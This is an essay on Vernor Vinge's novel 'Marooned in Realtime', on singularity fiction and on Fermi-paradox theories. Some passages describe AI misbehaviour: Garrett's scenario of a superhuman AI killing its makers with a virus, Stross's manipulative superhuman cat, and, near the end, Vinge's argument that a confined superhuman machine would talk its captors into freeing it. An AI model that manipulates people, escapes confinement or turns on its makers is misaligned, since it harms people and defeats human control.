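Vinge also gave the theories to characters whom readers will not trust equally. Chanson, a murderer, holds the alien theory, a woman who would like the colony to fail holds the theory of self-destruction, and Mudge, the town crank, believes in the Second Coming. Young found the portrait of Mudge offensive, though he adds that Mudge's belief is more generous than it looks, since Mudge expects God to come back for any stragglers who repent. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* attributes the idea that humanity evolved and left to Lu, the heroine of the final battle, and Blumenthal, the last witness, and suggests that Vinge favours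 it "though he doesn't ever come out and say so". If Chanson had stranded Marta because he was convinced that humanity became divine, and a calm and likeable Blumenthal had remembered new weapons in the final years, most readers would finish the book believing in a war, even though the ruins would be the same.

The plot also favours the singularity in that Marta and Yelén want the colony to grow until it can have its own, and the reader hopes they succeed. That would be good only if the first singularity was good for the people who went through it. If Raines is right, the Korolevs are helping the last human beings repeat what killed everyone else. Vinge could have let that possibility darken the ending, but he gives it to Raines, the least sympathetic person in town.

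Vinge never proves what kind of event it was, but he uses the witnesses, the plot and the afterword to lead readers to conclude that it involved minds greater than human. What those minds were is less clear. In *Re: Singularity*, a 1998 mailing-list message, Hal Finney argued that the evidence from the character who lived closest to the event does not point to advanced artificial intelligence. He thought it pointed to technology that gave people something like telepathy and joined them into a group mind.

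The novel leaves open whether any of the people who disappeared survived, since a singularity could itself have ended in extinction. In the 2005 talk, Vinge called the singularity "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism", which fits either outcome. At the end of the novel, the 150 remaining people have Genet's stolen future generations, the Korolevs' factories and a plan to follow the rest of humanity, but they don't know whether the others died.

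## Was it the first? Earlier and later fiction about humanity passing out of reach

Stephens calls *Marooned in Realtime* the first work of science fiction explicitly devoted to the technological singularity. Paul Lucas, reviewing a later novel for the magazine Strange Horizons, also puts Vinge's book first, though he dates it to 1988. The bolder claim that Vinge was the first novelist to treat a singularity as an event horizon is harder to defend, because in at least three well-known earlier novels most of humanity goes somewhere that the people who remain cannot follow: Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954) and Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), which Bear expanded from a story in the June 1983 *Analog*.

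### Three earlier departures

In Clarke's *Childhood's End*, aliens called the Overlords take charge of the Earth, end war and poverty, and wait until human children begin to dream of distant planets and move things by thought. The children lose their separate personalities, merge, and join the Overmind, a vast mind that has absorbed many other species. No adult can go with them, and the chief Overlord explains to the parents what is happening. The Overlords are far cleverer than people but can never join the Overmind, so a species' intelligence doesn't determine whether it can join.

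Clarke also has a character very like Vinge's travellers. Jan Rodricks stows away on an Overlord ship that flies at nearly the speed of light. He ages a few months while eighty years pass on Earth, and he returns as the last man. Relativity carries him into the future, as a bobble does Brierson. But Rodricks returns in time to see the children, and he describes their departure over the radio as they destroy the planet.

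The change in Anderson's novel has a natural cause. For millions of years the Solar System has been passing through a region of space that slows nerve cells, and one day the Earth comes out of it. Every animal with a brain becomes several times more intelligent. A rabbit works out how to escape a trap, and ordinary people reach the equivalent of an IQ of about 500. Anderson writes many scenes from the viewpoint of a physicist whose mind is growing. The characters come to speak in fragments and gestures, which Anderson writes out as full sentences for the reader.

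Most of these people leave for the stars. The Earth goes to the cleverer animals and to people who used to be mentally disabled, such as the farmhand Archie Brock, who is now roughly as intelligent as an average person was before. *Brain Wave* therefore ends with ordinary human minds on an Earth that greater ones have abandoned, thirty-two years before *Marooned in Realtime*. The main difference is that Brock knows where everybody went. Vinge admired Anderson and dedicated *A Deepness in the Sky* to him. Anderson's explorers also blunder back into the region where nobody can think properly, which looks like a forerunner of Vinge's later Zones of Thought, which make superhuman intelligence impossible in some parts of the galaxy.

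*Blood Music* comes closest to Vinge on the cause of humanity's disappearance. Vergil Ulam, a biotechnologist in California, engineers his own white blood cells so that they can learn. When his employer orders him to destroy them, he injects them into himself instead. The cells become intelligent together, rebuild his body and spread to other people. They soon dissolve nearly everyone in North America into living, thinking matter. Bear follows one infected scientist into the cells' own world. He also follows Suzy McKenzie, a slow-witted young woman whom the cells leave unchanged, through an empty New York.

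Ulam's cells meet Vinge's test for a singularity because they are greater-than-human minds created by technology. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that Vinge cited *Blood Music* in his 1993 essay. By his definition, *Blood Music* is a novel about a technological singularity, and it came out the year before *Marooned in Realtime*.

| Novel | Cause | Does the reader see the change? | Who remains | Is the cause explained? |
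|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Childhood's End* | Psychic evolution, which aliens supervise | Yes, from outside | The parents, a returning traveller and the Overlords | Yes, by an Overlord |
| *Brain Wave* | The Earth leaves a region that slows thought | Yes, partly from within | People of ordinary intelligence and cleverer animals | Yes, by scientists |
| *Blood Music* | Engineered cells become intelligent | Yes, from outside and within | The few whom the cells spare, and people on other continents | Yes, from the early chapters |
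| *Marooned in Realtime* | Unknown, though probably greater-than-human minds | No | People in bobbles, and one away in space | No |

The last row differs from the others mainly in what the reader learns, and even there Vinge had predecessors of a sort. In Clifford Simak's *City* (1952), a machine converts people into creatures that can live on Jupiter. Their minds work far better in the new bodies, and nearly everyone emigrates. Intelligent dogs inherit the Earth, and thousands of years later their scholars dispute whether human beings ever existed. The dogs know as little about what happened as Vinge's colonists do, but Simak has already told the reader. Brian Aldiss's "Old Hundredth" (1960) also takes place among intelligent animals on an Earth that humanity has left. Jack Dann and Gardner Dozois included it in their 2005 anthology *Beyond Singularity*, although Aldiss wrote it more than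 twenty years before Vinge first used the word "singularity".

More narrowly, *Marooned in Realtime* does seem to be the first novel to call such an event a singularity, build its plot on whether one occurred, and keep the reader as ignorant of the answer as the characters are. The earliest quotation of the word from a story in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction dates from 1989. This is only weak support, because the dictionary doesn't quote Vinge's novel and could have missed other books too.

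### Ways round the problem

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction surveys how writers avoid portraying a superhuman mind directly, and most of its examples fall into four groups.

Some writers tell the story through a witness whom the change has affected less, or differently. In James White's "The Conspirators" (1954), a cat and some rodents become intelligent ahead of the human characters. Archie Brock and Suzy McKenzie are also such witnesses. A writer can describe what the witness sees without knowing what the greater minds are thinking, but the reader then learns little about those minds beyond their effects.

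Other novels centre on an atypical person in a world that has already changed. The heroine of Masaki Yamada's *Ada* (1994) is a far-future version of Ada Lovelace, the 19th-century mathematician, and in Paul Melko's *Singularity's Ring* (2008) five teenagers form a single person. Readers can sympathize with these characters because they differ from most of the beings around them, but for the same reason the characters show little of what everyone else has become.

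A third group of writers end their stories before the event. The Encyclopedia's examples include Warwick Collins's *Computer World* (1993) and David Marusek's *Counting Heads* (2005), where the characters feel the strain as it approaches. A writer can also skip the event and resume the story afterward, as Vinge does with his bobbles.

(A writer can also have a society forbid the machines. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), people banned thinking machines long before the story opens. The Peace Authority does much the same for Vinge in *The Peace War*.)

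*Marooned in Realtime* uses more than one of these methods. The bobbles skip the event, the travellers are outside witnesses, and Blumenthal's memories end just before it. Vinge adds a reason for the reader to care about the gap. Many novels skip centuries, and readers seldom mind because the author tells them whatever matters. Vinge puts a detective after the gap and gives him suspects who each want a different answer, so the missing years become part of the plot.

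### Stiegler and MacLeod

Marc Stiegler, an American writer and software developer, openly acknowledged Vinge in "The Gentle Seduction", which *Analog* published in April 1989. A character asks whether the listener has heard of Singularity and attributes the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", a slip that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction preserves. The character defines it as a time when technology changes so fast "that the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". This definition omits greater-than-human minds, which Vinge considered the crux, so a simpler version of the idea was already circulating three years after the novel.

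Stiegler also disagrees with Vinge about whether an ordinary person could follow. His heroine accepts one small improvement at a time, none of them large enough to refuse. She swallows a pill that mends her back, and much later another that installs a computer in her head. She understands each step when she takes it, and by the end she is helping humanity through its first meeting with an alien mind. She keeps up with rising intelligence, as Vinge's friend in robotics intended to do, but many others in the story lack the steadiness to survive the change. The publisher's description of Stiegler's collection *The Gentle Seduction* (1990) calls technology the "gentle seducer". The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's reprinted the story twenty-one years later as *Marc Stiegler's Gentle Seduction*.

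Although Stiegler can show that every step is small, the heroine's final state is many steps from the reader's, and he still has to describe it in sentences that a reader in 1989 could follow. The argument that she understands it herself is persuasive, but the reader has to take her word for what it is like.

The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod treated the singularity as a political and military problem. A speaker in *The Stone Canal* (1996) promises that people will one day control it as they learned to control fire and lightning. In *The Cassini Division* (1998), some people have turned themselves into very fast software minds and settled at Jupiter, where their descendants threaten everyone else. The Cassini Division is the force that guards against them, and it is named after a dark gap in Saturn's rings. The narrator admits that the name began as a joke, in a passage quoted in *Re: MacLeod's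 Cassini Division* (Van Sickle, 2000).

MacLeod's narrator knows where the posthumans live and how they came about, and she has to decide whether to kill them. She doubts that they are conscious, whereas Vinge's survivors never get near enough to the missing people to ask. The joke about "the Rapture for nerds" comes from MacLeod's novel, but people had already been mocking believers in the singularity for a few years. A 1994 piece in *Science Fiction Eye*, also quoted in the dictionary, describes enthusiasm for the singularity as an illness whose victims think it pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics.

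### Stross tries to go inside

Charles Stross, a British writer and former programmer, took two approaches. *Singularity Sky* (2003) puts the event about three centuries before the story. As Lucas summarizes it in Strange Horizons, an artificial mind called the Eschaton arises in the late 21st century so quickly that nobody notices. It instantly removes nine-tenths of humanity from the Earth and scatters them over thousands of light years and up to millennia into the past. It denies being God but issues one commandment, that nobody may travel back in time to interfere with its history.

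Stross's novel nearly reverses Vinge's situation. Most people vanish in both, but Stross's missing billions are ordinary people who turn up alive on other planets, and the Eschaton, the greater mind responsible, has told them in plain language what it wants. It is protecting itself, and Stross could write it because any human ruler would recognize that aim.

He also shows a smaller upheaval up close. Visitors called the Festival reach a backward colony and offer its people anything they want in exchange for stories or information. Rebels get machines that can assemble any object from atoms, and the old order collapses within days. Lucas calls this the colony's own social and economic Singularity. Readers can follow it because the colonists' minds stay much the same while their circumstances change.

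*Accelerando* (2005), which Stross assembled from nine stories in *Asimov's Science Fiction*, is the most determined attempt to show the singularity itself. It follows three generations of one family through the 21st century and beyond. The world of the first stories is full of inventions but still recognizable. Later, superhuman minds dismantle the planets to build a Matrioshka brain, a shell of computers around the Sun that runs on its light. They also replace the economy with one that no unaltered human can take part in. The surviving people, who call these minds the Vile Offspring, move to floating cities in Saturn's atmosphere.

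Vinge told Lightspeed that Stross's *Accelerando* was probably "the most courageous walkthrough into the Singularity". He added that Stross himself said the part that reaches the 2070s was no longer a serious attempt to describe what such a world would be like. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists *Accelerando* among the books that use outside witnesses, since its characters can copy themselves and return from the dead but remain essentially human. Stross gets closer to the Singularity than Vinge did, but he too largely stops short of portraying superhuman thought. His cleverest device is the family's robot cat, which turns out to be a superhuman intelligence that plays a pet because people are easier to manipulate that way. The cat appears often, but the reader learns almost nothing about what it thinks.

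Stross later lost patience with the singularity, writing in *dude you broke the future* (Stross, 2018) that it looked like a religion and that he would "wash my hands" of it as an explanation. Judging by the technology of 2018, he saw little evidence that self-directed artificial minds were coming soon, and expected instead "self-optimizing tools that defy human comprehension". He thus separated two ideas that Vinge had joined, still expecting people to make things they couldn't understand but no longer expecting those things to have minds of their own.

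### Banks and the etiquette of leaving

In the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, such departures are a routine part of galactic life. An old and advanced civilization may decide to "Sublime", or leave the material universe for a higher plane of existence. *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) follows one people, the Gzilt, through the last weeks before they go, and its heroine chooses to stay. The Gzilt have debated the matter and set a date, and poorer species are already squabbling over what they will leave behind.

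Banks supplies nearly everything that readers such as Jon Mountjoy found missing in Vinge, including the public announcement and the people who refuse. Still, no one can say what the Sublime is like. Even a machine mind far more capable than any human can convey almost nothing about the experience after returning from it. Banks keeps the limit on understanding but removes the mystery about what happened, as Vinge could have done.

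This resemblance doesn't show that Banks borrowed from Vinge. He was drafting Culture novels in the 1970s, before Vinge had used the word "singularity", and stories of beings who outgrow matter are much older than either writer. MacLeod and Stross, however, use Vinge's term for the event he described. A 2004 summary in Slashdot's *The Singularity Blinds Sci-Fi* links Stross and the novelist Cory Doctorow to "Vinge's Singularity", but those are the summarizer's words. Using the term shows the influence of Vinge's idea, which writers could have met in his 1993 essay, but it doesn't show that anyone took the empty Earth from *Marooned in Realtime*.

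### A rapture without a timetable

MacLeod's joke has stuck because the events look so similar. In a rapture story, people disappear instantly, and those left must work out why. *Left Behind* (1995), by Tim LaHaye and Jerry B. Jenkins, is the best-known example. Vinge had noticed the likeness well before MacLeod, as Jason Mudge's theory shows.

The survivors in both stories can also hope for a second chance. LaHaye and Jenkins's characters missed the Rapture because they didn't believe, but they can still be converted and saved. For Vinge's colonists, that chance is the singularity that their descendants may reach.

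But being left behind doesn't reflect on the worth of Vinge's survivors, as it does in a rapture story, where God chooses people by their faith. The survivors in *Marooned in Realtime* missed the disappearance only because they were in bobbles or far out in space. They include a kidnapped policeman and investors who were waiting for their interest to accumulate.

The survivors also differ in what they know. Gribben (2006), in *The USA in rapture fiction*, observes that rapture novels have repeated the same basic prophetic chronology since the early 20th century, while their political villains change with the times. In the version that Hal Lindsey and Carole C. Carlson popularized in *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), the Rapture comes first, followed by seven years of tribulation, and then Christ returns to rule for a thousand years. Anyone left behind can look up what happens next. In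 *Left Behind*, a pastor has recorded a videotape to explain the Rapture to the people who miss it. Vinge's survivors find no such message and have no scripture to tell them what the event was, and nothing follows it for fifty million years.

Critics who make the comparison are usually aiming at people who expect a real singularity. First Things, a religious journal, argued in *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common* that believers in each expect it at a specific moment, and that both expectations rest on faith in things unseen. A pseudonymous enthusiast gave the standard reply in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* (Singularity Utopia, 2011), that the singularity is the opposite of religion because it depends on confidence in human abilities and not on miracles. This answers the charge of believing in the supernatural, but people can have too much faith in human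 abilities as well. Stephens adds a historical link in the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who expected human intelligence to evolve towards an "Omega Point" analogous to the mind of God. Broderick, who takes the singularity seriously, settles for a compromise: "neither Apocalypse nor Parousia but some secular mix of both". (Parousia is the theologians' word for the Second Coming.)

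The charge fits Vinge's afterword better than his novel. Lindsey and Carlson suggested in 1970 that the prophecies could come true within about forty years of 1948, which was within the lifetime of most of their readers. Vinge's afterword gives his readers the same kind of expectation. In 1999, Brand reported in his Long Now Foundation chapter that some enthusiasts had agreed on 2035, give or take a few years, for what they called the "techno-rapture". The novel's colonists have no such date to wait for and must first do generations of work.

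## Vanished civilizations and the Fermi paradox

The colonists' only evidence from outside the Solar System comes from Della Lu, who learned in nine thousand years of mostly solitary exploration that intelligent life is extremely rare. She found only two other civilizations. Both were long dead and had vanished much as humanity did, and she could not prove what had happened to either.

### Three vanishings instead of one

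Everyone in town can fit this news into what they already believe. Chanson can say that the same enemy killed all three peoples and that intelligence is rare because something keeps wiping it out. Raines can say that any species clever enough to build weapons ends up using them. Blumenthal can suppose that wherever technology keeps improving, greater minds arise and then leave. Mudge could claim that God also called the others home, although his scripture mentions only one planet.

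Evidence favours one theory over another only if it was more likely under that theory. Suppose a colonist thinks a singularity is three times as likely as a war, and that Lu had a one in ten chance of finding two more vanished civilizations under either theory. After her news, the odds are still three to one (3 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.1). Lu would have needed more specific evidence to change them, such as pictures of bomb craters, or a series of dated alien machines that became rapidly more powerful towards the end.

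Her discoveries count against a purely local accident. If a single failed experiment had killed humanity, there would be no reason to expect anything similar elsewhere. Her failure to find a living civilization is also significant, because one would have been easier to find than a dead one.

Nine thousand years was not long enough for Lu to search the galaxy thoroughly. If she had spent one day at each star, she would have visited about 3.3 million stars, or one in 30,000 in a galaxy of a hundred billion. If those stars were typical, finding two dead civilizations among them would imply about 60,000 in the whole galaxy. She presumably chose promising stars and looked at many others through telescopes, so the number in the novel could be far smaller. Still, civilizations can be very rare among stars and have arisen thousands of times.

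### Fermi's question and Vinge's answer

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" As Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) explain in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, he was puzzled because the galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life at each one should have produced many civilizations, some of them visible by now.

The age of the galaxy makes the puzzle harder. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) write that a civilization would need one million to 100 million years to spread across the galaxy. The galaxy's thin disc is about ten billion years old, which is long enough to do this a hundred times even at the slowest of those speeds. They suggest that nobody did because exponential growth is unsustainable. Vinge's travellers have a further clue, because no one came to take the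 Earth during the fifty million years it lay almost empty.

Around 1995, Vinge told Kevin Kelly of Wired that the singularity might explain the paradox. He said there had long been two theories, that civilizations exterminate themselves and that they become too weird for anyone to interact with. He had come to favour the second, "because I can see us becoming weird". The first is Raines's theory applied to every inhabited planet, and the second is close to Blumenthal's.

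But we could detect a civilization without understanding it. Even if its aims were unintelligible to us, it would still use energy and give off waste heat, which a telescope could detect. Vinge's remark explains why nobody has had a conversation with these greater minds, but not why the stars look untouched. They would also have to go somewhere else or leave very little trace.

### Into inner space

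John Smart, an American futurist, gave the full statement of his idea in the 2012 paper *The transcension hypothesis*, which claims that sufficiently advanced civilizations invariably leave our universe. He had published a version by June 2002, when *Practical Cosmology* (Prisco, 2002), a mailing list post, summarized it and compared it to the Transmuters in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (Smart, 2021), Smart says he first presented it at an academic meeting in 2010.

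Smart draws an analogy with biology, where much of evolution is unpredictable but embryos develop predictably, which is why identical twins end up so alike. He suggests that the universe also has a few developmental processes with predictable results, including the growth of intelligence. In his view, civilizations find ways to do more with less space, time, energy and matter, and so move into what he calls "inner space", becoming smaller and denser until they reach something like a black hole.

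He thinks a black hole might be an ideal place to compute, gather energy, merge with other civilizations and perhaps produce new universes. Because time runs slowly close to a black hole, someone there could also travel into the future, much as Vinge's travellers do in their bobbles.

The paper makes predictions that astronomers could check. A civilization's stray radio and television signals should stop "without exception" once it enters its own technological singularity. The oldest civilizations should lie in a ring nearer the centre of the galaxy, so astronomers should find fewer planets with signs of life there. Smart also predicts an ethical rule against sending messages or probes, because a civilization that received one would become more like the sender, and the two would have less to learn from each other when they eventually met.

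Smart calls a civilization that stays in ordinary space a "developmental failure" and argues that such failures are very rare. The argument relies heavily on a comparison with embryos, which develop reliably because natural selection has removed the lineages that did not. The universe could have become similarly reliable only if universes reproduce and inherit traits. Smart suggests that black holes may copy universes, but nobody has observed this.

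### The trouble with exceptions

Even if some process reliably makes civilizations vanish, a single exception could be enough to spread through space. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in an August 1996 mailing list message, *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1996), replying to a suggestion that people might become "transcendent post-humanity" and explore software worlds before they ever colonized space. He wrote that people absorbed in virtual reality would still want more hardware to run it on. He saw no reason why every member of every such society should be uninterested in acquiring more matter and energy, and thought that a single interested person could probably start an unstoppable expansion.

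If 1,000 civilizations have arisen and each withdraws with probability 0.99, an average of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 remain visible. If their choices are independent, the chance that none remains visible is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000.

| Chance that each civilization withdraws | Average number still visible out of 1,000 | Chance that none is visible |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
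| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The same arithmetic applies within a civilization. If it has a billion members, and each has one chance in a billion of setting off to colonize the stars, the chance that all of them stay is only about 37%.

A defender of transcension can reply that the choices are not independent. If physics makes inner space overwhelmingly attractive to any sufficiently intelligent mind, then all of them will go there. Hanson allowed for something like this when he wrote that expansion might lose its appeal if it were always easier to get matter and energy by creating a "baby universe". But the defender then needs evidence for the physics other than the silence of the sky, which the theory is supposed to explain.

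The objection applies equally to Raines's theory. Sandberg and colleagues point out that even if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% could still spread, so the paradox would largely remain. Chanson's theory does better, since a single early civilization that hunted down all the others would leave no exceptions. However, that civilization ought to be visible itself.

How serious a problem this is for Vinge's singularity depends on how many civilizations his galaxy has had. If there were only the three that Lu knew about, and each had a 99% chance of vanishing, there would be a 97% chance that all three vanished. Even if each had a 90% chance, all three would vanish 73% of the time. If there were 60,000 others outside her search, at least one should still exist.

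### The Great Filter

Hanson developed his argument in an essay, also called *The Great Filter*, which he last revised in September 1998. It lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads across the universe: the right star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and colonization. As far as anyone can see, nothing has completed all nine. At least one step must therefore be far harder than it looks, and Hanson calls the combined difficulty the Great Filter.

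The history of life on Earth doesn't show which step was hard. Hanson illustrates this with someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The easiest lock takes 0.01 hours on average, and each of the others takes ten times as long as the one before. The attempt almost always fails. When it succeeds, the last three locks take an average of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, although they would normally take 1, 10 and 100. People exist only because every step happened in time, so a step that took evolution a few hundred million years could have been moderately hard or nearly impossible.

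He guesses that there were about nine hard biological steps, then adds finding a suitable planet and avoiding self-destruction, which makes eleven. If the chance of passing each were one in a hundred, the chance of passing all of them would be one in 10²². The visible universe has about 10²¹ stars by his count, so it would not be surprising to find no other civilizations. In this version, self-destruction accounts for only one of the eleven factors of a hundred.

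Hanson thinks most of the filter probably lies in biology. He says the expectation that every advanced society will become peaceful or spiritual, and so stay at home, is closer to wishful thinking than to social science. Such a change could explain much of the silence only if societies in situations like ours almost always went through it.

He also criticizes theories like Chanson's. Probes sent out to destroy life could also colonize the systems they visited, which would produce more probes and deny resources to competitors. In the novel, humanity's supposed exterminators left a habitable planet unused for fifty million years.

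The essay's best-known conclusion is that discovering extraterrestrials would probably be bad news, since the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the more of the filter must lie ahead. Lu's discovery is about the worst news of this kind, because two other species reached civilization and neither lasted.

Still, the colonists can't learn from Hanson's argument whether to be afraid, because his filter includes anything that prevents a visible, lasting expansion. Civilizations that left for a black hole and civilizations that killed themselves both fail to pass it. Hanson even calls baby universes perhaps the most optimistic explanation physics offers, provided that making one reliably prevents everyone else nearby from leaving, for instance by causing an explosion as powerful as a supernova.

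### Garrett's two answers

Readers soon connected the filter with the singularity. On a mailing list in September 1996, one reader suggested that the filter might lie ahead because artificial intelligences would have to be benevolent and able to contain ruthless systems, "or the whole thing comes down". Hanson answered that if the filter lay ahead, humanity had only one chance in 10²⁰ of starting an expansion, and ought to become obsessed with finding and avoiding disasters.

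Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, developed a version of this idea nearly thirty years later in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024). He assumes that civilizations arise elsewhere and that all of them develop artificial intelligence. Rival groups turn it into weapons, which might start a nuclear war. If they survive that, a superhuman intelligence might find its makers a nuisance and kill them with an engineered virus. Settling other planets would spread the risk, but space travel advances much more slowly than computing. Garrett therefore expects a civilization to last only 100 to 200 years after it becomes detectable.

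He puts this lifetime into the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions, such as the fraction of suitable planets where life appears, and then by the average lifetime of a civilization. Garrett takes about 0.1 for the astronomical factors together and, optimistically, 0.1 for the biological and technological ones. With a lifetime of L years, the number of civilizations is

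N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

This gives one or two at any time, few enough for radio searches to have missed them.

The calculation counts civilizations that are broadcasting now and leaves out whatever they built. At Garrett's rate, a new civilization appears about once a century. If that rate had held for ten billion years, a hundred million civilizations would have appeared. If only one in a hundred had left behind a working superhuman intelligence, a million such machines would have had time to spread.

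Garrett concedes that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. Because we see no sign of one, he infers that the calamity usually destroys the machines as well. That makes sense for a nuclear war, which could destroy computers along with cities, but much less for a virus, which would kill only people. An intelligence able to eliminate its makers deliberately would presumably have arranged to survive without them.

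Astronomers have looked for large-scale activity by any sort of mind. Sandberg and colleagues cite a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight. This is good evidence against machines that use nearly all of a galaxy's starlight, but weaker evidence against machines that use less.

A year later, Garrett offered almost the opposite explanation. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, proposes a "transcendence filter", in which civilizations may be common and long-lived but soon advance beyond anything we know how to detect. He supposes that a technology improves by a factor of a million between the time it becomes visible across interstellar space and the time its successor replaces it. A million is about twenty doublings, so

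years of visibility ≈ 20 × doubling time in years

If technology doubles every century, a civilization remains visible for 2,000 years. If it doubles every five years, the civilization is visible for 100 years, and if it doubles every year, for 20. With 20 years of visibility, Garrett's Drake equation gives an average of 0.2 visible civilizations in the galaxy.

He points to the Earth's radio signals, which within fifty years changed from a few powerful transmitters to billions of weak mobile devices. He also admits exceptions, since some civilizations might leave beacons running for thousands of years, and large structures around a star could last for millions. Slow-growing civilizations would be visible for longer, so astronomers would be more likely to find them. These exceptions bring back the problem in the table, because they include exactly the structures that astronomers could see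 from far away. Within sixteen months, one astronomer had defended something like Raines's explanation and something like Blumenthal's, citing the lack of detected civilizations as evidence for both.

### Quiet machines

Two proposals from 2026 differ on whether artificial minds would want to expand. The astronomer Sergei Popov suggests that people want a galactic empire largely for prestige or romance, and that civilizations which let rational machines make their decisions would lose interest. Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, summarizes this view in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) and replies that a rational machine would still want backups. Ivliev makes a similar reply to Smart, arguing that a civilization can do most of its thinking in inner space and still send archives to other stars.

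The cost would be small. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what nine hours of sunlight deliver to a square kilometre of space near the Earth. It could cross a hundred light-years in ten thousand years and the whole galactic disc in ten million. Ivliev argues that a backup is worth sending whenever

pV > c

where p is the chance of a catastrophe at home, V is the value of what would otherwise be lost, and c is the cost. Since c is tiny, he thinks that some civilizations would certainly do it, and he concludes that no old civilization with self-sustaining industry in space ever arose within reach of us.

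The inequality leaves out some risks, such as a distant copy becoming a rival or drawing the attention of something worse. Ivliev's probes are also small, hibernate and avoid living planets, so one could be in the Solar System now without anybody having noticed. He recommends searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits for such objects, and a thorough search that found nothing would support his argument. Until such a search is done, the lack of visible probes is weak evidence that there are none.

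In *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, Vinn (2026) questions the assumption, shared by all these authors, that advanced intelligence leads to technology. A mind that already had immortality, perfect memory and direct communion with others would not need technology, so it might never build anything to detect. That is possible, but it requires minds to acquire these abilities without machines, and no known process would let them do so.

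### Perhaps nobody was ever there

Sandberg and colleagues think the paradox comes largely from bad arithmetic. People who use the Drake equation usually enter a single best guess for each factor, as if they knew it exactly. Sandberg's team shows the effect with a made-up example in which nine factors, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 0.2, multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star.

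The best guess for each factor is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is less than one in 10⁴³. If a computer instead repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, 21.45% of the resulting galaxies are empty. The average is still 100 civilizations, but a few very crowded galaxies account for much of it, and a few low draws are enough to leave a galaxy empty.

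Nobody knows how often life begins on a suitable planet, and "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" lets the rate vary over many tens of orders of magnitude. Combined with the other factors, this gives an average of 27 million civilizations per galaxy but a median of only 0.32. Before considering the lack of any sign of other civilizations, the paper estimates a 52% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Including that evidence puts the chance that we are alone in the galaxy between 53% and 99.6%, depending mainly on whether the absence of interstellar settlers is counted.

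A critic can object that "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses such a wide range for the origin of life that an empty galaxy was bound to look likely. To guard against this, the paper also sets every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, and still finds a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Randomly combining other scientists' published guesses gives a 30% chance. Independent life on Mars would weaken the paper's case considerably, because it would show that life starts easily.

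If they are right, explaining the real sky's silence doesn't require a singularity, wars or hunters. The silence would mainly show that life seldom begins, and would reveal very little about how civilizations end. Their method also undermines Garrett's estimate of one or two civilizations, which depends on a single optimistic guess about biology.

In Vinge's novel, Lu found two other civilizations in our galaxy, both dead, so life begins often enough that we shouldn't expect to be alone. Other galaxies should have produced civilizations too, and the observable universe contains at least a hundred billion galaxies. Something must have stopped nearly all of those civilizations from spreading where Lu could see them, but she couldn't learn what it was from either of the two she found.

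## Can humans predict anything about minds greater than their own? The dispute from 1993 to 2026

In March 1993, at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. The characters in his novel look back on such an event from fifty million years later, but in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked what anyone could know about it beforehand. Most of the later dispute starts from this essay.

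### Four routes and a deadline

Vinge named four ways that minds greater than human might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity. The links between people and computers might become so close that users counted as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human brain directly. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been predicting such minds for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

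The dates depended on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knew. At a workshop in 1992, a minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while another minority suspected they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gain takes 20 years and a ten-billionfold gain takes 66, so hardware would match the brain by about 2012 or about 2058. Vinge's window includes 2012 but ends long before 2058.

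Vinge thought that if a singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it, because any government that banned the research would only ensure that somebody else achieved it first. He also didn't think people could keep the resulting machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their houses by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. One week for the captors would give a prisoner more than 19,000 years to think of advice that would help them and also set him free. Builders could instead put rules into the machine's mind, but Vinge expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the rivals.

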